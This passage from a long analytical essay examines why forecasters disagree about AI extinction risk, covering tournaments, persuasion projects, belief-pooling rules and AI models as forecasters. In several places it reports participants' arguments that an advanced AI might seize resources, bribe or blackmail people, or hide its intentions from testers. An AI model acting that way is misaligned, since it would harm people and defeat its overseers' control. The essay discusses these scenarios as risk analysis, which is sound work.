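4. Each team read another mixed team's summaries, and everyone made a final forecast.

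The organisers couldn't reward accuracy on forecasts about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in an earlier technical report, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy is so slow. The tournament therefore paid bonuses for accuracy on questions with early answers, for written reasons that other people found persuasive, and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

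The final medians for events by 2100 were far apart. For AI and nuclear war, the experts in the table specialize in the risk in question. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Factor in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
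| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. In odds, though, they disagreed almost as much about extinction from nuclear war as from AI, by about 9 decibans in each case. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of the dispute may therefore be about how fragile humanity is, which a debate about AI alone wouldn't address.

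Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the answer. Consistent with this explanation, people who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

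Both findings also have explanations other than biased reasoning. Someone who expects AI to be useful and manageable until it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. People could overestimate how worried others are because they spend most of their time with worried colleagues. The findings also concern only the worried side. The superforecasters didn't change their estimates much either, so a theory of biased reasoning has to apply to them as well.

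The exchange may also not have been good enough to persuade anyone. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that discussing them among a dozen other topics for a couple of months couldn't make up for that. Peter McCluskey, a participant, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted having no argument ready for intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

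Other participants, who communicated mainly in writing, complained about the format in comments on FRI's announcement. One, who described their team as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, said replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast. Another said a conversation in a comment thread had never changed their mind, and they had wanted to set up calls. One participant wondered whether the separate teams in the second stage had encouraged people to be loyal to their side.

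A commenter also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have differed from those who left, perhaps by being more open to unusual ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. We therefore can't infer from the tournament what experts in general would think after four months of argument. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had come due by mid-2025, so neither had an obvious reason to defer to the other.

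### The 2023 project

FRI designed its next project partly to answer these complaints. The project ran in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI, and had just 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended or approved these 11.

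The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Both groups then argued on an online forum, where moderators started discussions on the main points of dispute and stepped in when a few exchanges became combative. Each participant also had a one-to-one video call every two weeks, and these calls produced many of the cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists on AI risk. FRI paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

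Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at the start and again at the end.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The two groups' medians were about 25 decibans apart at the start and 23 at the end. The concerned group accounts for slightly more than half of this change. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side as a group. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they changed their minds or read the question more closely, four lowered theirs, and one raised a number only to correct a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

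Argument seems to have caused little of this movement. GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three said they did so because of how policymakers or society were responding. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more feasible. A fourth had learned more about how often animal species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from an existential catastrophe to a future in which AI takes control without causing one, and the sixth gave no reason.

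FRI had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts on the same two dates without taking part, so it could not subtract the effect of the news. The two-deciban shift combines the effects of eight weeks of argument and eight weeks of eventful news. The news might also have hidden some persuasion, if arguments that raised people's estimates coincided with events that lowered them.

### Four explanations for why the gap remained

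Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides had misunderstood each other. After the project, they asked participants for the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics' arguments included the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real-world evidence for the theory. The concerned group listed the same points when describing the sceptics' case. The sceptics correctly named fast progress in AI, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure to be incautious as arguments for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

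The summaries were incomplete. Several sceptics argued that 2100 is too early for AI to be that dangerous, and that there isn't enough evidence that AI would want to harm people. Neither argument appears as a separate item in the concerned group's summary of the sceptics' case. The sceptics' summary of the other side leaves out the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Each person could name only three arguments, so they may have understood more than they wrote. But the sceptics' two arguments concern timing and AI's goals, where Rosenberg and colleagues later locate much of the disagreement.

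The economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test" would be a stricter check. A sceptic writes the case for concern, and concerned readers try to pick it out from essays by people on their own side. If they can't, the sceptic understands the case well enough to pass for a believer. In the 2023 project, the researchers themselves judged how similar the summaries were, and some participants told them that the other group had misunderstood their arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in the conclusion; "moderate" seems right.

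Different expectations about the near future seem to explain little of the disagreement between the groups. If they explained most of it, learning the answers to questions about 2030 should bring the groups together, but even the best shared crux would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. Participants were also poor judges of what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would make little difference, but several of them later became less worried because policymakers had started to take an interest.

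Disagreements about the longer term seem more important. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by then. The sceptics argued that it might not take control, because there could be a long tail of important jobs that AI still can't do, as with self-driving cars, and because its physical abilities might lag behind its mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development, and that an AI without robots could still act in the physical world by bribing or blackmailing people.

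The groups also disagreed about what an advanced AI would want. Sceptics pointed out that only a small share of possible goals require getting rid of humans. One sceptic, Blake, noted that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned group answered that an AI wouldn't need to hate humans, because almost any large goal would give it a reason to take the resources humans live on. People have driven many species to extinction this way without intending to, so the cockroach example doesn't answer the argument. But it does show that a hardy species can survive when people have no motive to exterminate it, which is relevant to estimating the risk of human extinction.

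Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two sides have different worldviews. Both accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thinks it is the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than they are.

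According to a concerned participant with the alias Teshi, the sceptics list the things that have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group lists the things that have to go right for humanity to survive and multiplies those. If each list has five independent items and everyone gives every item a 50% chance, the sceptics' method puts the chance of extinction at 3% and the concerned group's method puts it at 97%. These results differ by 30 decibans, which is more than the gap between the two groups' actual estimates.

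The two lists can't both be correct for the same five steps. If extinction requires all five to go wrong, one success is enough to prevent it. Opponents can therefore go through the steps together and ask of each one, "If this goes well and everything else goes badly, is humanity safe?" For example, a sceptic may think that strict government enforcement of limits on dangerous AI would prevent a catastrophe on its own, while a concerned person may think that a single secret project could still cause one. This is a causal disagreement about enforcement, which is easier to investigate than a difference in worldview. They should also ask how far the steps depend on each other, since multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong answer if the same failure would make several go badly.

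The worldview explanation is the least well tested of the four. It mostly describes the disagreement that remained after the other three, and the project had no way to change someone's worldview and see whether their estimate changed too. Recruitment may also have created some of the difference in worldview. Superforecasters earn that title by doing well on short-range questions, where base rates work, and AI safety researchers choose a career that rests on theoretical arguments. A sceptical AI researcher and a worried superforecaster might have reasoned quite differently from the typical members of these groups.

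### How far the project answered its critics

The participants spent far more time on AI than those in the tournament did and actually spoke to one another, and the concerned side had people who knew its arguments well. So it is hard to argue that the sceptics stayed sceptical only because nobody had explained the danger to them.

The project is weaker evidence about how the concerned group would have responded to more exposure to the other side. They spent an average of about four hours a week on it, well under half as much time as the sceptics. The special reading and expert sessions were mainly for the sceptics. A fairer design would have given the concerned group readings by the strongest critics of AI risk and sessions to question them.

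FRI also chose people who already disagreed strongly, and chose the concerned ones for their ability to present their side's views. Such people are probably among the hardest to persuade, so the results don't show what would happen to an undecided scientist or official who spent 80 hours listening to both sides. Testing that would be more useful for many purposes. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether a smaller group that works well together would do better meeting in person with researchers to help.

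Relations between the groups were fairly good. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Mutual hostility therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

### Where opponents have moved or found common ground

People sometimes change their minds in structured exchanges. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once a household earned about $75,000 a year. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people. For everyone else, it kept rising with income. Each had been right about part of the pattern, which they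 could establish because the data already existed.

Scored forecasting may also moderate people's views. In *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes found that people who took part in forecasting tournaments afterwards held more moderate political views than people who hadn't made forecasts, and thought their opponents were less extreme. This may be because forecasters on political questions regularly find out that they were wrong, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament couldn't get that feedback on their forecasts of extinction by 2100.

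Earlier research had found that when an AI answered a believer's specific reasons for accepting a conspiracy theory, their belief weakened substantially and the effect lasted. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that this also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the content of the conversation seems to matter more than any special trust in machines. A human opponent could do the same by answering the reasons a person actually gives instead of the standard ones for their side. But the AI could use a large body of evidence against most of the conspiracy theories, and neither side has anything like that on AI extinction. Another limit is that the experiments measured persuasion, and the same technique could persuade people of something false.

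The audience survey at the Harvard event on AI risk is harder to interpret. The median was higher afterwards, but the later figure assumes "unimpeded" AI development, so the wording could explain some of the difference. The people who stayed to answer the second survey may also not have been typical of those who answered the first.

Some opponents have looked for common ground without trying to agree on a probability. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI surpassing humans within a few years. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that governments should watch for companies secretly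 using AI to speed up their own research. They probably agreed on most of this already, so the statement isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. But readers who had seen the two sides as complete opposites could now see that they disagree mainly about how soon and how suddenly such an AI might arrive.

Kokotajlo also took part in an experimental "anti-debate" on AI regulation with the policy writer Dean Ball. Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy* describes how the two first debated in the usual way, then made the best case for each other's views, attacked their own arguments and looked for a joint proposal. The format is quick and cheap, and criticising one's own side in public might make it easier to concede points later. Boeree didn't measure whether it changed either speaker's opinion or the audience's.

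AI systems may be able to do some of the mediator's work, which would make longer exchanges less expensive. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a project in which AI helped psychologists who disagreed about how strongly members of minority groups stand out to observers. Opponents can test that question in a laboratory. In a dispute about catastrophe, an AI could still draft summaries for each side to correct, or point out when two people are using a word differently. Both sides would have to trust the AI, and they might not if they are arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

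### When no experiment can decide

McQueen and Müller, a philosopher and a physicist, designed a procedure for theoretical disputes that opponents can't readily settle by experiment. One person is the advocate of a theory and the other is its critic:

1. They identify the theory's weak points and agree on what kind of argument would answer the critic's concerns or show that the theory needs revision.
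2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory in their own words and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects mistakes.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they apply to the agreed version.
4. The advocate replies using only what supporters of the theory have already published. The two repeat this step and the previous one as often as they need to.
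5. They stop when one of them makes a concession. Either the critic accepts that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the advocate accepts that the theory needs new ideas.

If the advocate can answer every objection with a familiar argument, the exchange hasn't succeeded yet, because neither person has learned anything. An impartial mediator is optional.

The claim that an AI with almost any goal will try to gain power would suit this procedure, since the sceptics in the 2023 project doubted theoretical arguments of this kind. A sceptic would first have to defend the claim well enough to satisfy a believer. The sceptic could then object, as a participant named Dean did in 2023, that deceiving people takes effort, so a deceptive AI should perform worse than an honest one and developers would be less likely to end up with it. If the believer could answer only by adding an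 assumption about how developers train AI, they would have to concede that the original argument was incomplete. The two could then look for evidence about the new assumption.

McQueen and Müller developed the procedure through two projects in which they took turns as advocate and critic. Their *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports the project on Müller's theory that the physical world isn't fundamental. McQueen's objections led to new developments in the theory, but McQueen still believes in an external world and Müller still defends the alternative. They leave readers to decide whether the replies to those objections succeed.

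Nobody has yet independently shown that the procedure works. The participants judge whether an argument is new enough to count, and after months of work they have an incentive to decide that it is. The procedure also doesn't require participants to give probabilities, so two people could complete every step and remain 23 decibans apart, a factor of about 200 in the odds. A pair who use it to discuss catastrophe should each write down a probability for every premise before they start and again when they finish.

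## Deciding how much another person's probability should move yours

After an exchange like the one in 2023, each participant knows the other side's probability and has to decide how much to let it change their own. A sceptic at 0.12% could ignore the concerned group's 20%, adopt it, or settle somewhere in between. Another person's probability is evidence, so Bayes' rule applies to it as it does to other evidence, such as a lapsed treaty. The sceptic has to estimate how likely the concerned group would be to say 20% if a catastrophe is coming, and how likely they would be to say it if one isn't.

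Suppose the sceptic thinks that people who choose a career in AI safety have a 90% chance of giving a probability as high as 20% if catastrophe is coming, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the sceptic should move from 0.12% to 0.18%. If the sceptic thought the same people had only a 3% chance of giving that answer when catastrophe isn't coming, the ratio would be 30 and the sceptic should move to 3.5%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would take that prediction seriously without asking for their evidence, because people can make such claims whether or not aliens are coming.

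Few people could work out these ratios for everyone they disagree with, so economists and philosophers have looked for more general answers.

### When two people can't agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people can't knowingly disagree at all. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The two people start from the same prior.
2. Each updates by Bayes' rule on whatever they have privately observed.
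3. Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

It follows that their probabilities are equal. To see why, let *E* be everything that is common knowledge between Ana and Ben. Ana may have made any of several observations consistent with *E*, and her probability for the hypothesis would be *p* after each of them, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge that her probability is *p*. Her probability given *E* alone is an average of those probabilities, so it is also *p*. By the same reasoning, Ben's probability given *E* alone is his current probability, *q*. Since they share a prior, their probabilities given *E* must be the same, so *p* equals *q*.

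In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), the economists John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis prove that two people who take turns stating their probabilities, and update each time, will end up agreeing. The proof assumes that they share a prior and that the number of possible observations is finite.

For example, a dealer draws one card from nine, numbered 1 to 9, and Ana and Ben estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Ana learns only whether the card is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The card is a 1.

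| Speaker | Probability | What the listener can now rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because Ana would have said 0 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 5 and 6, because Ben would have said 0 |
| Ana | 1/3 | 4, because Ana would now be certain |
| Ben | 1/3 | |

Ben lowers his probability from 1/2 to 1/3 because Ana *repeated* her number after hearing his. Each works out what the other must have seen, rather than compromising on a number in between. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows."

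A number can also be a poor summary of what someone knows. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Both say 1/6, whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If one of them says "I rolled a 6", the other knows whether the dice match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare for perfect reasoners. If the dice were slightly loaded, each roll would give a slightly different probability, and anyone who heard it to enough decimal places could work out the roll. But people say "about 20%", and their listeners can't reconstruct years of reading from that. Harford wonders whether trading such estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or a good way to avoid one. The dice example suggests that people should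 trade reasons as well as estimates.

The two sides in 2023 exchanged numbers for eight weeks and barely moved, but an onlooker can't prove from the numbers alone that they were irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite list of alternating probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfect reasoners with a common prior. In one example, both reasoners say 25% twice and then both say 75%. The only exception is that if one of them is completely certain, the other must agree at once. These conversations need carefully arranged information, however, so it is more likely that the participants in 2023 didn't meet Aumann's conditions.

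### Different priors and different readings

The common prior is the assumption that most obviously fails in disputes about catastrophe. If Ana bases her prior on displaced species and Ben bases his on past technologies, they can know each other's probabilities exactly and still disagree.

Ana can still learn from Ben's probability if she also knows his prior. In the ledger example, Ben went from 0.5% to 0.45%. Suppose he changed his estimate because of evidence Ana hadn't seen. That evidence multiplied his odds by only about 0.9, so if she trusts his reading of it, she should multiply her own odds by 0.9 too. His estimate is low mainly because his prior was low, and she can argue with him about that separately.

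People with different priors will end up agreeing if they see enough of the same evidence and know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that they may not end up agreeing if they are even slightly unsure of those probabilities. Different priors can therefore matter in the long run, although economists have often assumed that they don't.

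Suppose laboratories test thousands of AI models and find that 40% of them misbehave. Ana thinks a rate near 40% is five times as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Ben thinks it is only half as probable, perhaps because he expects a dangerous AI to hide its intentions. They therefore differ by a factor of 10 on how this result should change the odds of catastrophe, and a million more tests won't narrow that gap. More tests would measure the rate more precisely, but Ana and Ben already agree on the rate and disagree about what it implies.

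Acemoglu and colleagues describe inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site would be strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites would seem conclusive. If the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. Finding more residue can therefore count for or against a programme, depending on how much there is.

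Surprisingly little doubt is enough to produce lasting disagreement. Each person can be almost certain that they will eventually learn the truth and that the other person won't. But the result doesn't hold for every kind of doubt. In the main example Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, disagreement lasts if people give unexpected frequencies a probability that falls off slowly. If it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution, they will still agree in the end. Even people who end up disagreeing may come close to agreement for a long time first. So the theorem shows only that two rational people can disagree forever about AI.

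Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they can learn what a barometer reading means by seeing each day whether it rained. Nobody can learn what a 40% failure rate means for human survival that way.

### Equal weight, the evidence, or more than either

Philosophers have mostly discussed a narrower case, disagreement between "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race from the same spot. You think horse A won, and your friend is just as sure it was horse B. According to the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen defend, you should give your friend's judgement the same weight as your own. You have no reason to trust your eyes more just because they are yours. Many philosophers take this to mean that you should both move to the average of your two probabilities.

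The strongest objection to splitting the difference is that it leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two analysts read the same file on nuclear false alarms. One reasons carefully and gets 2%, while the other makes a mistake and gets 10%. If both move to 6%, the careful analyst gives up the answer the file supports, and the correct reasoning counts for no more than the mistake.

Thomas Kelly defends the opposing view that it can be reasonable to keep your original belief. If you judged the evidence correctly, it still supports your answer after someone else has misjudged it. But the analyst who made the mistake feels just as sure of having read the file correctly, so "stay with what the evidence supports" is good advice only for people who already know which of them is right. If both sides of the AI debate follow it, they will stay at 20% and 0.12%, which can't both be right.

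It is also hard in practice to decide who counts as a peer, because people can't compare how often they have been right about human extinction, as they can with horse races. A sceptic who thinks people on the other side are wrong about intelligence, the goals of AI systems and the value of theoretical arguments has little reason to regard them as equally reliable.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) considers people whose evidence may differ. It starts from Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and asks an equally qualified colleague, who works it out separately and is 96% sure of the same dose. A doctor who adopted the average, 96.5%, would become slightly *less* confident after a colleague had confirmed the answer, which seems wrong. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead, a rule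 they call Upco. The doctor's odds are about 32 to 1 and the colleague's are 24 to 1, which gives 776 to 1, or 99.9%.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if you assume that a person's chance of reporting a probability *q* is proportional to *q* when the hypothesis is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false. The likelihood ratio of their report is then *q* / (1 − *q*), which is their odds.

Another advantage of multiplying odds over averaging is that the order in which you meet people makes no difference. Someone at 30% who averages with a person at 50% and then with one at 80% ends at 60%, but they would end at 52.5% if they met the same two people in the opposite order.

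The strongest objection to Upco is that it counts shared evidence twice. Two people who each give a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six have odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying gives 1 to 25, or less than 4%, although they agreed and were right. Easwaran and colleagues accept that the basic rule isn't suitable in such cases, and offer a version that divides out what both people already knew:

new odds = your odds × their odds / shared starting odds

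If two friends in Southern California both know that 80% of days there are sunny, and both say 80% for Saturday, this version leaves them at 80%. In the die example, it leaves them at 1/6. But the method requires people to agree on a starting point, and they often disagree about that when estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

The result also depends on which opinions people multiply. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a proof that, for opinions about an objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. Suppose Ana and Ben study a kind of laboratory accident with an unknown yearly rate, and both start by treating all rates as equally likely. Ana has records of 20 years without an accident, and Ben has records of a different 20. By Laplace's rule, each gives a probability of 1/22 to an accident next year. If they multiply the probabilities they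 give to every possible rate, they get 1/42, the right answer for 40 years without an accident. If they multiply only their odds for next year, they get 1 in 442, which is far too low. If they had both read the same 20 years of records, the right answer would still be 1/22.

### Combining 20% and 0.12%

An onlooker combining the two medians from the 2023 exchange into a single number can get very different results depending on the method. The last two rows use the version of Upco that divides out a shared starting probability.

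| Rule | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10% | One side is right, and each is equally likely to be |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | Both sides judged the same evidence, with errors of similar size in decibans |
| Multiply the odds | 0.03% | The two sides have separate evidence, and both started at 50% |
| Multiply, shared start of 1% | 2.9% | The two sides have separate evidence, and both started at 1% |
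| Multiply, shared start of 0.1% | 23% | The two sides have separate evidence, and both started at 0.1% |

In odds, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 1,000, or 30 decibans. The two sides were only 23 decibans apart, so the choice of rule can matter more than the original disagreement.

The last row gives a higher probability than either side does. If both sides started at 0.1%, the concerned group found strong evidence of danger and the sceptics found almost nothing either way, so the combined evidence points towards danger. If they started at 50%, both sides found evidence of safety, and the result is lower than either number. Someone who hears only "20%" and "0.12%" can't tell which of these happened.

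The choice of method matters much less when the probabilities are near 50%. If one person says 40% and another says 60%, averaging, the geometric mean and plain multiplication all give 50%. When one probability is very small, the average depends almost entirely on the larger one, so one alarmed person can keep the group's estimate high. Claire, the sceptic who gave 0.0000001%, could cut her estimate another hundredfold, and its average with 20% would still be 10%. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one very confident sceptic can pull it close to zero. For 20% and Claire's original estimate, it is about 1 in 63,000, and Claire's hundredfold cut would lower it tenfold. If Claire said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, however worried everyone else was.

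The choice can also change decisions. A government that could buy complete protection for 1% of the cost of a catastrophe should do so if the probability is 10% or 1.7%, but not if it is 0.03%.

Plain multiplication is the easiest rule to reject, because the two groups spent eight weeks discussing the same arguments and certainly didn't start at 50%. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two sides have different worldviews. If only one can be right, averaging the probabilities makes more sense than taking their geometric mean, which would be reasonable if the groups differed through many small errors in weighing the evidence.

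The weights don't have to be equal. An onlooker who thinks there is a 10% chance that the concerned side is right, and otherwise trusts the sceptics, should put the probability of catastrophe at about 2.1%. As with the weights on reference classes, a sceptic can stay near 0.12% only by being almost certain that the other side is wrong.

### Whether AI can provide a third opinion

Two people who can't agree might seek a third opinion, and AI systems are now an obvious choice. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a forecasting tournament under way that summer. In half an hour, they can do research that would take a person a week. They also sometimes misapply probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make. Their successes are on questions that are resolved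 early, so this record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each model answered five times, without web access. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 varied five times as much. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers. Estimates rose with the model's price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the range the models considered plausible.

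The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard launched in September 2026, gives lower figures for the next few decades, though for a different event, a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Each figure is the median of forecasts from four leading models. The institute compares these figures with forecasts from its expert panel, which answered a similar question.

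| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | Four AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

These numbers are compatible with Kauk's 10%, which has no deadline and includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control. The four models' estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%, about a fivefold difference in odds.

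Kauk warns that the 241 models' answers are "not independent judgments", so their close agreement is weaker support for 10% than it would otherwise be. The models learned from much of the same text, which includes published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. A person who has already read those surveys would count them again by also moving toward the models' answer. Newer models agree more closely than older ones, which could mean that they understand the question better or that their training data and methods have become more alike.

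Other research suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models from different companies forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

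*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 241 models are worth only 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, 241 people would be worth about five.

Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both sensibly give an event 30% will both be 70 points too low if it happens and 30 points too high if it doesn't. Their errors match even though neither made a mistake. The figure also comes from older models, such as GPT-4o.

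Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of luck by using multiple-choice questions. On one set of about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people might also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so there is little reason to expect the newest models to be more independent.

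Correlated errors can remove most of the benefit of combining forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the combined forecast of COVID-19 cases that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published. This forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline. According to the paper, the reduction would have been 97% if the individual forecasts had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. The 97% seems too high, because averaging independent forecasts divides the typical error only by the square root of their number. For the 28 models in the paper's illustration, each 5% better than the baseline, the reduction would be about 82%, still far more than 34%.

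The models may not be independent of people either. Spiro found that, across five topics, the models tended to overestimate or underestimate the probability of events in much the same way as human forecasters did before ChatGPT was released. Five topics are too few to be sure, but a model trained on human writing could easily pick up human biases. Someone who asks an AI to settle a dispute between two groups may get a blend of what those groups have already written.

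So it would be a mistake to count 241 models as 241 independent sources, or even as five. Someone who has read the expert surveys should probably change their estimate very little on learning that AI systems estimate 10%. They could learn more by giving a model a single line from a ledger, such as the absence of a deadly AI accident so far, and asking for its two probabilities and the past cases behind them. They can check those cases themselves, and any case they hadn't known about is new evidence, even if the model's final number isn't.

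## Using bets and prizes

Two people who still disagree after hearing each other's reasons can bet. A bet gives each of them something to lose by exaggerating, and it requires them to describe the event precisely enough for a stranger to say who won. Bets work well on next year's temperatures or test results but badly on extinction, because nobody could collect afterwards.

### Why the same odds can suit both sides

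Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory leak will kill at least 10,000 people by 2035, and Ben thinks the chance is 2%. Ben offers to sell Ana a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. The ticket is worth $20 to Ana and $2 to Ben, so both expect to gain at any price in between. At $11, Ana risks $11 to win $89, and each expects to make $9.

The two expected gains always add up to the payout times the difference between the probabilities, here $18. A bet therefore measures disagreement in percentage points, not decibans. Forecasters at 0.12% and 0.0012% are 20 decibans apart, but their combined expected gain on a $100 ticket would be about 12 cents, too little to justify negotiating terms.

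Market prices close to zero can also mislead. Polymarket users bet $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), most of the money was on "no". A 5.5% gain over a year means that a "no" share paying out $1 sold for about 95 cents, which seems to imply a 5% chance of the Second Coming. Much of that 5% is probably the interest people want for tying up their money. A market price that implied a 5% chance of catastrophe by next year could be inflated in the same way.

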